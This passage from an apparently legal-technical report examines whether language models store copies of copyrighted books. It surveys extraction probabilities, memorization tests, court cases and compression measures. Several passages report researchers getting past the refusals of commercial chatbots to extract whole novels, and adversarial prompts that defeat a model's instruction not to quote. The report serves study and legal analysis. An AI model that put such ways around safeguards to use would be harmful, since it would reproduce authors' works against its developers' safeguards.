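The comparisons depend on how much the user has to supply and how reliably the work then appears. By that standard, Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel. The same model failed to reproduce *Sandman Slim* in thousands of attempts, so it would not count as containing a copy of that book, at least on the evidence from current methods.

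#### Works that appear only occasionally

Some works fall between these two books because a model does produce them, but only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper see two ways to think about these works.

One way to think about memorization is to picture the model as a tree that branches at every token. If the branch that spells out a page of a novel is a stored copy, then every other branch is a stored text too, and a file that fits in one data centre would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It seems more sensible to say that none of these texts exists until the model generates it.

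The other is to compare the probabilities. The memorized page might have a chance of one in a thousand, while each of the other 999 outputs had a chance of one in a hundred million. That page is a hundred thousand times more likely than any of the others, which is hard to explain unless the model holds information specific to it.

Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a work of this kind is probably not a copy, because the model holds ingredients, and "a collection of ingredients is not an end product". The metaphor is not very good, because flour and eggs can make many different cakes. A model that favours one text over all the others by a factor of a hundred thousand is more like a recipe.

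Lemley and Cooper also acknowledge a practical difficulty. A page that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing may still be the most likely continuation of a prompt. Beam search, a decoding procedure that follows several promising continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds, could then produce that page every time. The number of attempts needed would depend on the software, not the weights. Lemley and Cooper are willing to treat works that beam search can recover as easy to extract, so only the works it misses remain in doubt. But the statute also covers methods of reading a work that people develop later, and a better procedure could leave fewer works in doubt.

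Cooper co-wrote both this test and the definition of memorization, but the two set different thresholds. A passage counts as memorized only if the model's probability of producing it is too high to be a coincidence, and one in a thousand is more than enough. To count as a copy under the functional test, the passage must also be reasonably easy to get out of the model. A model can therefore memorize a work without containing a copy of it, a possibility that Cooper and Grimmelmann's earlier essay ruled out.

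European data protection regulators have faced a similar question about whether a model trained on personal data still holds that data. In a 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights to see or correct their data apply to what a system takes in and puts out, not to the model. That is close to the position of Haviv and colleagues. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was less categorical in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that regulators must assess each model separately, and that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. This test also depends on how hard extraction is, but its threshold is much lower. Lemley and Cooper would call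 a model a copy only if extraction is easy, while the Board would call it anonymous only if extraction is very unlikely. A line that a model produces once in a thousand attempts could well count as present in the model if it is someone's home address, but not if it is from a poem.

### What would follow from a copy

If a model contains a copy of a work, the developer needs a defence even if nobody sees the copy, and copying a fairly small part of the work can be enough to require one. The consequences would be greatest for open models such as Llama, since each download would make another copy. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for treating open models more harshly, but think the harsher treatment follows from the statute. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, as the *Times* has asked in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. A developer could not easily avoid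 such an order by deleting one book from the model, because removing specific information from a trained model is very difficult.

Developers would have two main defenses. Courts disregard trivial copying, and have excused films that briefly show someone else's artwork in the background. A judge might extend that rule to a passage that no ordinary user could extract from a model. The copy in the weights might also be fair use for the same reasons as the copies used in training, as Judge Alsup assumed in *Bartz*. A court that found a copy in the model would then still have to consider the purpose of training and its effect on the market.

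Lemley and Cooper dislike the test they predict because its answer varies with the model and the work, and can change when researchers invent a better extraction method. A model could therefore be found to have contained many copies for years. They would prefer a rule based on whether a model actually generates infringing text. Congress could move toward such a rule by removing the word "reproduced" from the statute's definition of a copy, so that it covered only works that people can perceive or that someone communicates to them. But Lemley and Cooper fear that Congress would make other parts of the law worse if it reopened the subject.

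This is nearly what Haviv and colleagues want, but they think the law already works that way. Lemley and Cooper doubt that it does. American courts protect unpublished letters, which communicate nothing to the public, and the same definition of a copy applies to both protection and infringement.

A rule about outputs would also be harder to apply to open models. If someone downloads Llama and has it output a Harry Potter novel, the infringing text appears on that person's computer, and Meta can say it never produced the text. The author would have to sue individual users, or persuade a court that Meta is responsible for what they do with the model.

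## How much text can be extracted from a model

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to decide whether a model contains a copy of a book by asking how easily someone can extract the book from it. Researchers can measure this by giving the model the words just before a passage and calculating the chance that it will continue with the passage itself. If the chance is much higher than the passage's predictability can explain, they conclude that the model has memorized the passage.

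### The probability of a passage

The probability that a model will produce a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the passage, and $q$ is the probability that the model gives a token after everything before it. Anyone who has the weights can compute $p$ exactly by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. The chance of getting the passage at least once in $n$ separate attempts is then

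$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every attempt fails.

Most experiments use passages of 50 tokens. A model that produces such a passage on 95% of attempts ($p = 0.95$) must give each token a probability of about 0.999 on average, using the geometric mean (the number whose fiftieth power is $p$). A passage with $p = 0.001$ still needs an average of about 0.87 per token, and no more than three of its tokens could have a probability as low as 0.1, even if all the others had a probability of 1. The chance of getting this passage at least once in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

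Suppose instead that a model has never seen a novel but guesses well, giving its tokens an average probability of 0.3. The probability of a 50-token passage is then about $7 \times 10^{-27}$. In a billion attempts, the chance of producing it at least once would be less than one in a hundred million billion.

The passage with $p = 0.001$ is about $10^{23}$ times as likely as the ordinary one, so a researcher who gets it within a few thousand attempts has not been lucky. The model must hold information specific to that passage. People sometimes explain away verbatim output by saying that a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce Shakespeare, but the monkey would need far more than a few thousand attempts.

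### Comparing with text the model has never seen

The first experiments checked whether a model reproduced its training text, without calculating probabilities. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from a language model in 2021, and by 2023 researchers had a standard test. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data, had it always choose the most likely next token, and counted a success if the next 50 tokens matched the passage exactly. Companies adopted the test for their reports on new models.

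In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others got ChatGPT to output training data, although they did not know what OpenAI had trained it on. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting books from production language models* that the team compared ChatGPT's output with a large collection of text that stood in for the training data, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or about two pages of a paperback.

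The minimum length matters because models can guess short passages. The 0.3 in the worked example was only an assumption, and some texts, such as legal boilerplate, are far more predictable than a novel. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a claim of memorization is valid only if the researcher runs the same test on a second set of passages, the controls. These match the first set in source, format and length, but the model cannot have seen them, usually because they were written after its training ended. The model can reproduce the controls only by prediction, so only success beyond that level on the first set is evidence of memorization.

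For a passage under test and $N$ controls, they calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of controls that score at least as high as the passage})}{N+1}$$

If the controls are comparable, a passage that was not in the training data has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a $\hat{p}$ of 0.001 or less. With 5,000 controls, a passage must beat at least 4,996 of them to support a claim at that level.

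Researchers tested extraction on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers have published its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 articles in the training data and asked for the next ten. It got all ten right for 7.54% of the articles, compared with 1.84% for articles from the year after its training ended, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were no more than good guessing would produce. When the model was asked for the next 50 tokens instead, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from an article that turned out not to be new text.

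Matched comparisons also reveal when a prompt, rather than the model's training, accounts for the output. A chatbot will repeat new text on request as readily as text from its training data, so repeating a text is not evidence of memorization. The problem is less obvious with a published procedure that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorization. The procedure succeeds on Llama 2 13B with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line about missing every shot you don't take. But Cooper and colleagues also used it to make the same model output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. Llama may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this procedure cannot show that it did.

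### Two hundred books

Averages over a random sample of training data have limited use in a lawsuit about one novel. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore tested 200 books one at a time on 14 models that anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used to train their models. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest themselves, including famous novels, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

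The researchers took the first 100 tokens of each book, prompted the model with the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They then moved ten characters along and repeated the test until they reached the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 tests. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability of its second 50 tokens was at least 0.001.

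Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B. A random sample suggested that it had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, but these included virtually all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two books was in passages that three of the models would produce at least 1% or at least 50% of the time.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
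|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Models of about the same size can memorize different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek knows whether they trained those models on the whole book.

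The controls support these results. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, was not trained on whole copyrighted books. When tested on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced only famous quotations that appear all over the web, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The researchers also tested Llama on books from 2025, which it could not have seen. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. Of about 62,000 passages in one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only one had a probability as high as $10^{-16}$.

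#### Generating a whole book

These tests prompt the model with the book's own words at every step, so anyone using them to pirate a book would already need half of it. The researchers therefore checked whether Llama 3.1 70B could continue without those prompts. The model wrote out almost the entire 304-page first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. Its text was a 99.2% match to the original, and the procedure gives the same result every time. Lemley and Cooper report that the same code produced hundreds of pages of *1984* from its first sentence.

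Most of the differences between Llama's output and the printed Harry Potter were in formatting. However, Llama used American spelling, while the copy in Books3 has British spelling. This suggests that Llama learned the text at least partly from other copies. If so, removing Books3 from the training data might not have prevented the memorization, and a developer would have had to look for other copies of the novel too.

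The procedure's failure on *Sandman Slim* is consistent with the passage-by-passage measure, under which none of the 14 models had memorized more than 0.4% of the book.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor way to litigate memorization, because the extent of memorization differs from book to book, even for the same author. Coates was one of the thirteen authors in the *Kadrey* case, where the experts got no more than 50 tokens out of any plaintiff's book. But Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the study also used 50-token passages and prompted the model with Coates's own text each time. Still, a judge who saw only the experts' result would have been misled about how much of that book the model had memorized.

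#### Memorized but out of reach

A threshold of 0.001 is much higher than necessary just to tell whether the model has memorized a passage. To find a better one, Cooper and colleagues (2026) paired four books that Llama 3.1 had trained on with later books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The prequel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama had certainly seen, so they removed such quotations before using the prequel as a control.

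They set the threshold for each older book at the highest probability that the model gave to any passage of new prose in the later book. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds lay between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, or an average of about 0.29 to 0.38 per token. The assumed 0.3 per token was generous for an ordinary passage, because it is about the average for the most predictable passage of a new novel.

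By this measure, Llama had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its threshold. The results do not depend on borderline cases, because 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still qualified after the researchers raised the threshold by a factor of 100,000.

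Nobody could extract most of this text by ordinary sampling. A 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would require about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The researchers call a passage "extractably memorized" only if it clears the threshold and someone could also generate it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies.

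In the legal dispute, a critic can cite the 68.5% to argue that the model took something specific from Dan Brown's sentences, while a defendant can cite the 12.3% to argue that the book is not accessible in the model. The choice of controls also leaves some room for argument, since the later book may be more or less formulaic than the earlier one. Sherlock Holmes has no good control, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and there will be no new stories by him to compare.

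### Near copies

A test for exact matches fails if a single space is misplaced, whereas the standard in copyright law is whether two texts are substantially similar. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted continuations as matches if they differed from the original by up to five tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all these continuations is not feasible, since changing two tokens in fifty gives more than a trillion variants. The researchers used beam search to find the most likely ones and added up only their probabilities, so the reported figures are minimums.

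Llama 1 13B reproduces one passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word in about one of every seven attempts ($p = 0.143$). The standard test counts the passage as not extracted, because it checks only the model's top choices and a slightly different continuation is marginally more likely. The probability of getting either the exact passage or one of the near matches that the researchers found is at least 0.716, or about seven attempts in ten.

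The standard test found that OLMo 2 32B had memorized 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Calculating exact probabilities raised the figure to 1.42%, and allowing small differences raised it to 2.57%. The rate for articles the model had not seen stayed near zero with all three methods. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) had called the kind of memorization measured by the standard test a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, but here the test found less than a quarter of the memorization found when small differences were allowed.

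Counting only exact matches misses more passages in larger models. Allowing small differences added 76 passages of *The Great Gatsby* for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-weight version. For 1,289 of those 1,606, an exact match had zero probability because the researchers let the model choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step, and an unusual space after a dash can fall outside that list. No judge would excuse a copy because its spacing was wrong, so the counts that allow small differences are closer to what matters legally, though they still leave out close paraphrase.

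### Commercial models

Researchers can do all this with Llama because they have its weights. Users of a commercial chatbot see only the text that gets past its refusals and filters. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, by giving the model a short opening and having it continue. The table gives the most they recovered of the first Harry Potter novel.

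| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim run | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the books without the researchers first trying to bypass their safeguards, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers found a way around them. The researchers used different settings for each model, chosen to extract the most text, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized.

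Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and two out-of-copyright books, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, which can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

Without token probabilities, the researchers had to rely on the length of a match to rule out chance. They counted only near-verbatim runs of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. An exact run of that length is at least 100 tokens, so if each token had a probability of 0.3, the run's probability would be below $10^{-52}$. They also tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four had finished training, and none could continue it.

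In ruling for Anthropic, Judge Alsup assumed that the models had memorized books almost verbatim. The results show that this assumption was realistic for at least some books and one Claude model. They do not undermine his ruling, which depended on what reached Claude's users, because people who defeat a product's safeguards to study it are not ordinary customers.

Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

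### Twenty million conversations

Lawyers for AI companies prefer to count the text that customers have received. The news publishers in the New York litigation obtained a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI, and the company's expert searched it for their articles. He found 24 verbatim passages, or about one per 830,000 conversations (0.00012%). The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest passages that OpenAI's brief mentions from these searches were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI's other brief reports 14 passages from books, which came from a search for the book authors' works.

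OpenAI also describes tests designed to extract articles. Its expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. When he tried hard to extract 19 articles, he got an average of 2.3% of their text. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on GPT models that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI, they extracted text from less than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles.

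These are small percentages of a very large number of works. *The Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If 2.6% of those were affected, that would be about 157,000 articles.

PPC Land reports that OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that the plaintiffs' experts uncovered in *Google Books*. The comparison has some force, but the 16% was the most the experts obtained, while the 4.4% is an average, so a few articles could have been extracted nearly whole.

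#### Why the counts and the extraction results can both be right

A model can have memorized a great deal and still repeat very little of it to its customers. The share $r$ of conversations that contain a memorized passage is roughly

$$r = \sum_x u(x)\,p(x)\,s(x)$$

where $x$ is a prompt that could bring out a memorized passage, $u(x)$ is the share of conversations in which users enter it, $p(x)$ is the probability that the model continues with the passage, and $s(x)$ is the chance that no refusal or filter stops it. Extraction experiments on Llama measure $p$. The researcher chooses the prompts, so it does not matter how often anyone else would use them, and there is no filter. A count of conversations measures the whole sum, which depends heavily on what people ask.

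Suppose that one conversation in a million contains the opening of an article that the model has memorized so well that $p = 0.95$, and that nothing blocks the answer. Then $r$ is just under one in a million, a little below the 24 passages in 20 million conversations that OpenAI's expert found. A model might produce passages at that rate because it has memorized some articles thoroughly but users hardly ever ask for them, because it has memorized almost none, or because it has a good filter.

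The share is larger when measured against only the conversations expected to be relevant to the publishers' claims. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled conversations, or 200 to 1,200, to contain anything relevant. The 24 conversations are 2% to 12% of that number. This is a rough calculation, because it divides one side's count by the other side's estimate, and the relevant conversations would include summaries as well as exact copies. But it shows that much of the rarity comes from people mostly using ChatGPT for other things.

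The filter may explain less of it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more output logs, all from before it introduced its filter against regurgitation. PPC Land says the opening expert reports from both sides identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, the combined size of the two sets. That is a lower rate than in the original 20 million, but one would expect the added logs to raise the rate if the filter had been blocking a great deal. The experts may have counted differently, so this is only a hint.

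OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each had a single conversation and the rate of 0.00012% held, about 1,200 would receive a verbatim passage. Whether that is many depends on the legal question. Sag would judge training by what models output in realistic conditions, and under that test the figure supports OpenAI. An author whose article was reproduced in one of those conversations would still have an infringement claim, though perhaps over only a sentence or two.

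According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI cited the count of 24 again when it opposed the publishers' motion on 23 October 2026, to support its argument that training was transformative. The count is good evidence of what the product does, and the publishers' own experts came close to it. It is little evidence of what the weights contain, so it cannot be used to answer the question that the Munich court decided in GEMA's case against OpenAI.

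### When extraction fails

The absence of a passage from the weights is only one of several possible explanations for a failed extraction.

If an attempt to extract text fails, the prompt may have been too short. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But whole sections of *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prompt length. Neither could any text from new books, so the longer prompts were not simply making the text easy to guess.

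The product may also have refused. GPT-4.1 produced the first chapter of the Harry Potter novel and then declined to continue. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from the books they tried in a second, more intensive attempt on GPT-4.1. The 4.0% in the table therefore reflects where the model stopped answering, and its weights may hold much more. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further training can bring back long stretches of books that a commercial model had not seemed to contain.

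Repeated failure to extract a book's text is still some evidence that the model kept little of its wording. Llama 3.1 70B gave the passages of *Killer Instinct* almost the same range of probabilities as it gave a new book by the same author. That is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's refusal, because it directly compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two books and does not depend on whether the chatbot answers. A court could reasonably consider the comparison and ignore the refusal.

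#### Who can test a closed model

Outsiders usually cannot make that comparison for a commercial model, because companies do not disclose the token probabilities. They can only send prompts and read the answers, which is expensive for long books and hard to repeat. Ahmed and colleagues confined their work to about a month because the systems keep changing. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own app. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 70B can still check the Harry Potter result.

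The developer has the weights and can run any text through them with a modest amount of computing. The study of 200 books used 394 days of processor time for more than 3,000 experiments, or about three hours for each pairing of a book and a model. A litigant can get some of the same access through a court, as the news publishers did when their experts tested non-public GPT models.

An author who suspects that a commercial model has memorized her novel would learn most from a court order requiring the developer to preserve the weights and calculate the probabilities the model assigns to her text. For comparison, the expert would need a similar book from after training ended, or a random sample of documents that the developer had held back, as Wei and colleagues recommend. Because this test would not use the product, nobody would have to defeat a safeguard, and the developer could not object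 that the expert had used the product in a way no customer would.

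## Where learning ends and storage begins

If a court ordered a developer to run an author's novel through its model, the result would be a list of passages, each with the probability that the model reproduces it. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, will produce some passages of the first Harry Potter novel more than half the time and others only occasionally. Someone would have to choose the probability above which a passage counts as stored rather than learned from.

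Research on machine learning suggests that good predictors have to memorize some of their training examples, and that a model can retain any amount of information about a text, from none to all of it. Legal arguments, however, tend to treat learning and storage as opposites. The Munich court held that the European text and data mining exception covers training but not memorization, and Jakub Wyczik calls any memorization an unintended error.

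### Why good predictors remember rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied programs that sort examples into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal. The category "bird" covers a few very common kinds of photograph, such as pigeons on pavements, and a great many rare ones, which statisticians call the long tail.

Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs includes just one of a kingfisher seen from below. It looks like nothing else in the set, so the program can't work out from the other photographs that it shows a bird. The program can only memorize the answer or get it wrong. If roughly one photograph in 50,000 is of this kind, more will probably turn up when people use the program, and memorizing the answer will help. If the true figure is one in a billion, memorizing it is useless. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these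 cases, so the program has to memorize useless examples to avoid missing useful ones.

Feldman proved a version of this:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\,\text{single examples the program gets wrong}\,]$$

Here "single examples" are those whose kind appears exactly once in the training set, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of such a kind. One of Feldman's calculations has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A program that did not memorize them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of around 15%, which is a large increase.

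Some practical evidence supports this. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one example can change a model, so the model can't memorize individual answers. Feldman cites an experiment in which a model that read house numbers from street photographs was 92.8% accurate with ordinary training and 82.7% accurate with differential privacy. But privacy methods also add random noise to training, which could account for some of the loss. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

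Feldman's theorem is about memorizing labels, and memorizing that a photograph shows a bird is very different from storing the photograph. For a language model the difference is much smaller, because the label at each position in a text is the next word, so a model that memorized every label in a rare poem would have memorized the poem.

A model that memorized nothing would probably have learned less, so it is hard to argue that any memorization shows the developer was doing more than learning. Retaining rare examples can also make a model's analysis more accurate, which weakens the Munich court's reasoning that keeping song lyrics in a model serves no analysis. But songwriters can fairly reply that much of the benefit of memorizing a lyric word for word comes from predicting that same lyric when it appears again, which is the use they charge for.

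### Comparing models trained with and without a text

Feldman counted a label as memorized if the program got it right after training on the example and would probably have got it wrong otherwise. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same idea to text:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

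$S$ is a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in the text $x$ that the model predicts correctly. Counterfactual memorization is the average of $M$ over models that trained on $x$ minus the average over models that did not.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 of the 400 had seen any given document and 300 had not. Models that had trained on a press announcement in capital letters predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that had not. The difference was 4 percentage points for a routine article about stock options, because the same website had published many others that differed only in the company and the prices.

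Extraction tests and counterfactual memorization can give opposite results for the same text. Suppose the training data contains 500 copies of a famous novel. The model will recite it, so an extraction test will succeed. But a model trained on only 499 of the copies will recite it just as well, so each copy's counterfactual score is about zero. Now suppose a letter appears once, and training on it raises the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly from 30% to 80%. The letter's score is 0.5, which is high, but an extraction test would probably fail because most 50-token stretches would contain a wrong guess. In the news dataset, about 38,000 articles had near-duplicates, and those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39), whereas earlier studies had found that repetition makes text easier to extract.

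An author who sues over a novel is unlikely to care about the effect of one copy out of 500. The more relevant comparison is with a model trained without any copy of the novel, and perhaps without the long quotations from it on other websites. Nobody can afford to make that comparison for each disputed book, because it requires retraining a commercial model, probably several times. The models that Zhang and colleagues used had about 112 million weights and were trained on their data 60 times over, so their scores are a poor guide to how much a commercial model memorizes.

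#### A cheaper test

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining by comparing prompts instead of models. They divide the probability that a model continues a prompt $p$ with the text $s$ by the average probability that it produces $s$ after thousands of random prompts from the training data:

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

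The ratio is low for a phrase such as "John Doe", which is fairly likely after many prompts, and high for a phrase that follows only one prompt. In one test, the name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski scored 3, while a reference to "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" scored more than 3,000.

Tiwari and colleagues found that, in the largest OPT and Llama models they tried, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an ordinary test labels as memorized were merely common. The 90% figure comes from names only four tokens long. This is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' finding that about a quarter of apparent ten-token extractions were just good guesses, but it is weak evidence about long passages of a novel.

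The ratio is a rough substitute for retraining. On 50 passages for which the researchers retrained small models, it had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. The famous novel with 500 copies should get a high ratio, because a random prompt would hardly ever lead a model into its text, but a counterfactual score near zero. The ratio also needs a cut-off, which Tiwari and colleagues set separately for each model by averaging the ratios of text that is easy to predict. They warn that this does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

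### Prediction as compression

Information theory provides a single scale for all of these cases. Suppose two people have the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits (ones and zeros) as possible. The model gives both of them the same probabilities for the next token, so they can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. With a good code, a text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The training loss measures the same thing in different units, so a model with a lower loss on a text can encode it in fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains.

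The idea goes back to Claude Shannon in the 1940s. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues showed that modern language models work well as general-purpose compressors. The table applies the formula to a 50-token passage.

| Average probability per token | Probability of the passage | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10^{-50}$ | 166 |
| 0.3 | $7 \times 10^{-27}$ | 87 |
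| 0.5 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | 50 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | less than 0.1 |

A model that has learned only English might be near the top of the table. One that has learned the author's habits and her characters' names would be a little further down, and one that can recite the passage is at the bottom. The number of bits falls smoothly down the table, with no mathematical boundary between a model that has learned the author's style and one that has learned her sentences.

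Lemley and Cooper explain that describing a model as "compression" is a claim about averages. People often misread it as a claim that the model is an archive of its training data, like a ZIP file. A good model can encode typical text in few bits, but recovering the text takes both those bits and the model. When a passage needs almost no extra bits, the model alone is nearly enough to recover it. They call this special case memorization. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but add that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp.

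#### The shortest prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned compression into a test that they hoped courts could use. They look for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text $y$ exactly, and calculate

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text in tokens and $|x^*|$ is the length of that prompt. This is the adversarial compression ratio. If it is above 1, the prompt is shorter than the text, and they count the text as memorized. The prompt can be gibberish, because a search program chooses its tokens.

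The test gave sensible results at first. For Pythia 1.4B, it counted almost half of a set of famous quotations as memorized, along with some sentences from Wikipedia, but no random strings and no sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model's training. The test is also hard to evade. When the researchers instructed a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request, but adding a few well-chosen tokens still produced the quotation.

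Jalen Brunson's remark, which the model could not have seen, later passed the test too, with a ratio of 1.05 compared with 1.21 for Wayne Gretzky's line. Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the test's definition of success to get either result, because in 11 of their 16 runs the published program reported success even though the model did not write the text.

Counting tokens probably explains part of the problem. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 22-token prompt, the length of the Brunson prompt, can carry up to about 330 bits of information. The 23-token remark would need only about 76 bits if the model gave its tokens an average probability of 0.1. A prompt can thus be shorter than a text and still contain more than enough information to specify it. The search program's prompt did include several of Brunson's own words. Schwarzschild and colleagues knew they could have measured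 bits, but thought lawyers and judges would find token counts easier to understand. They also left the cut-off adjustable and suggested that the ratio could instead be compared with what an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used bits to measure a model's total capacity. Their measure compares the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

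$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

This is the number of bits the trained model saves on the text $x$ beyond what general knowledge would save. If the reference model needs 166 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 10, the trained model holds 156 bits specific to that passage.

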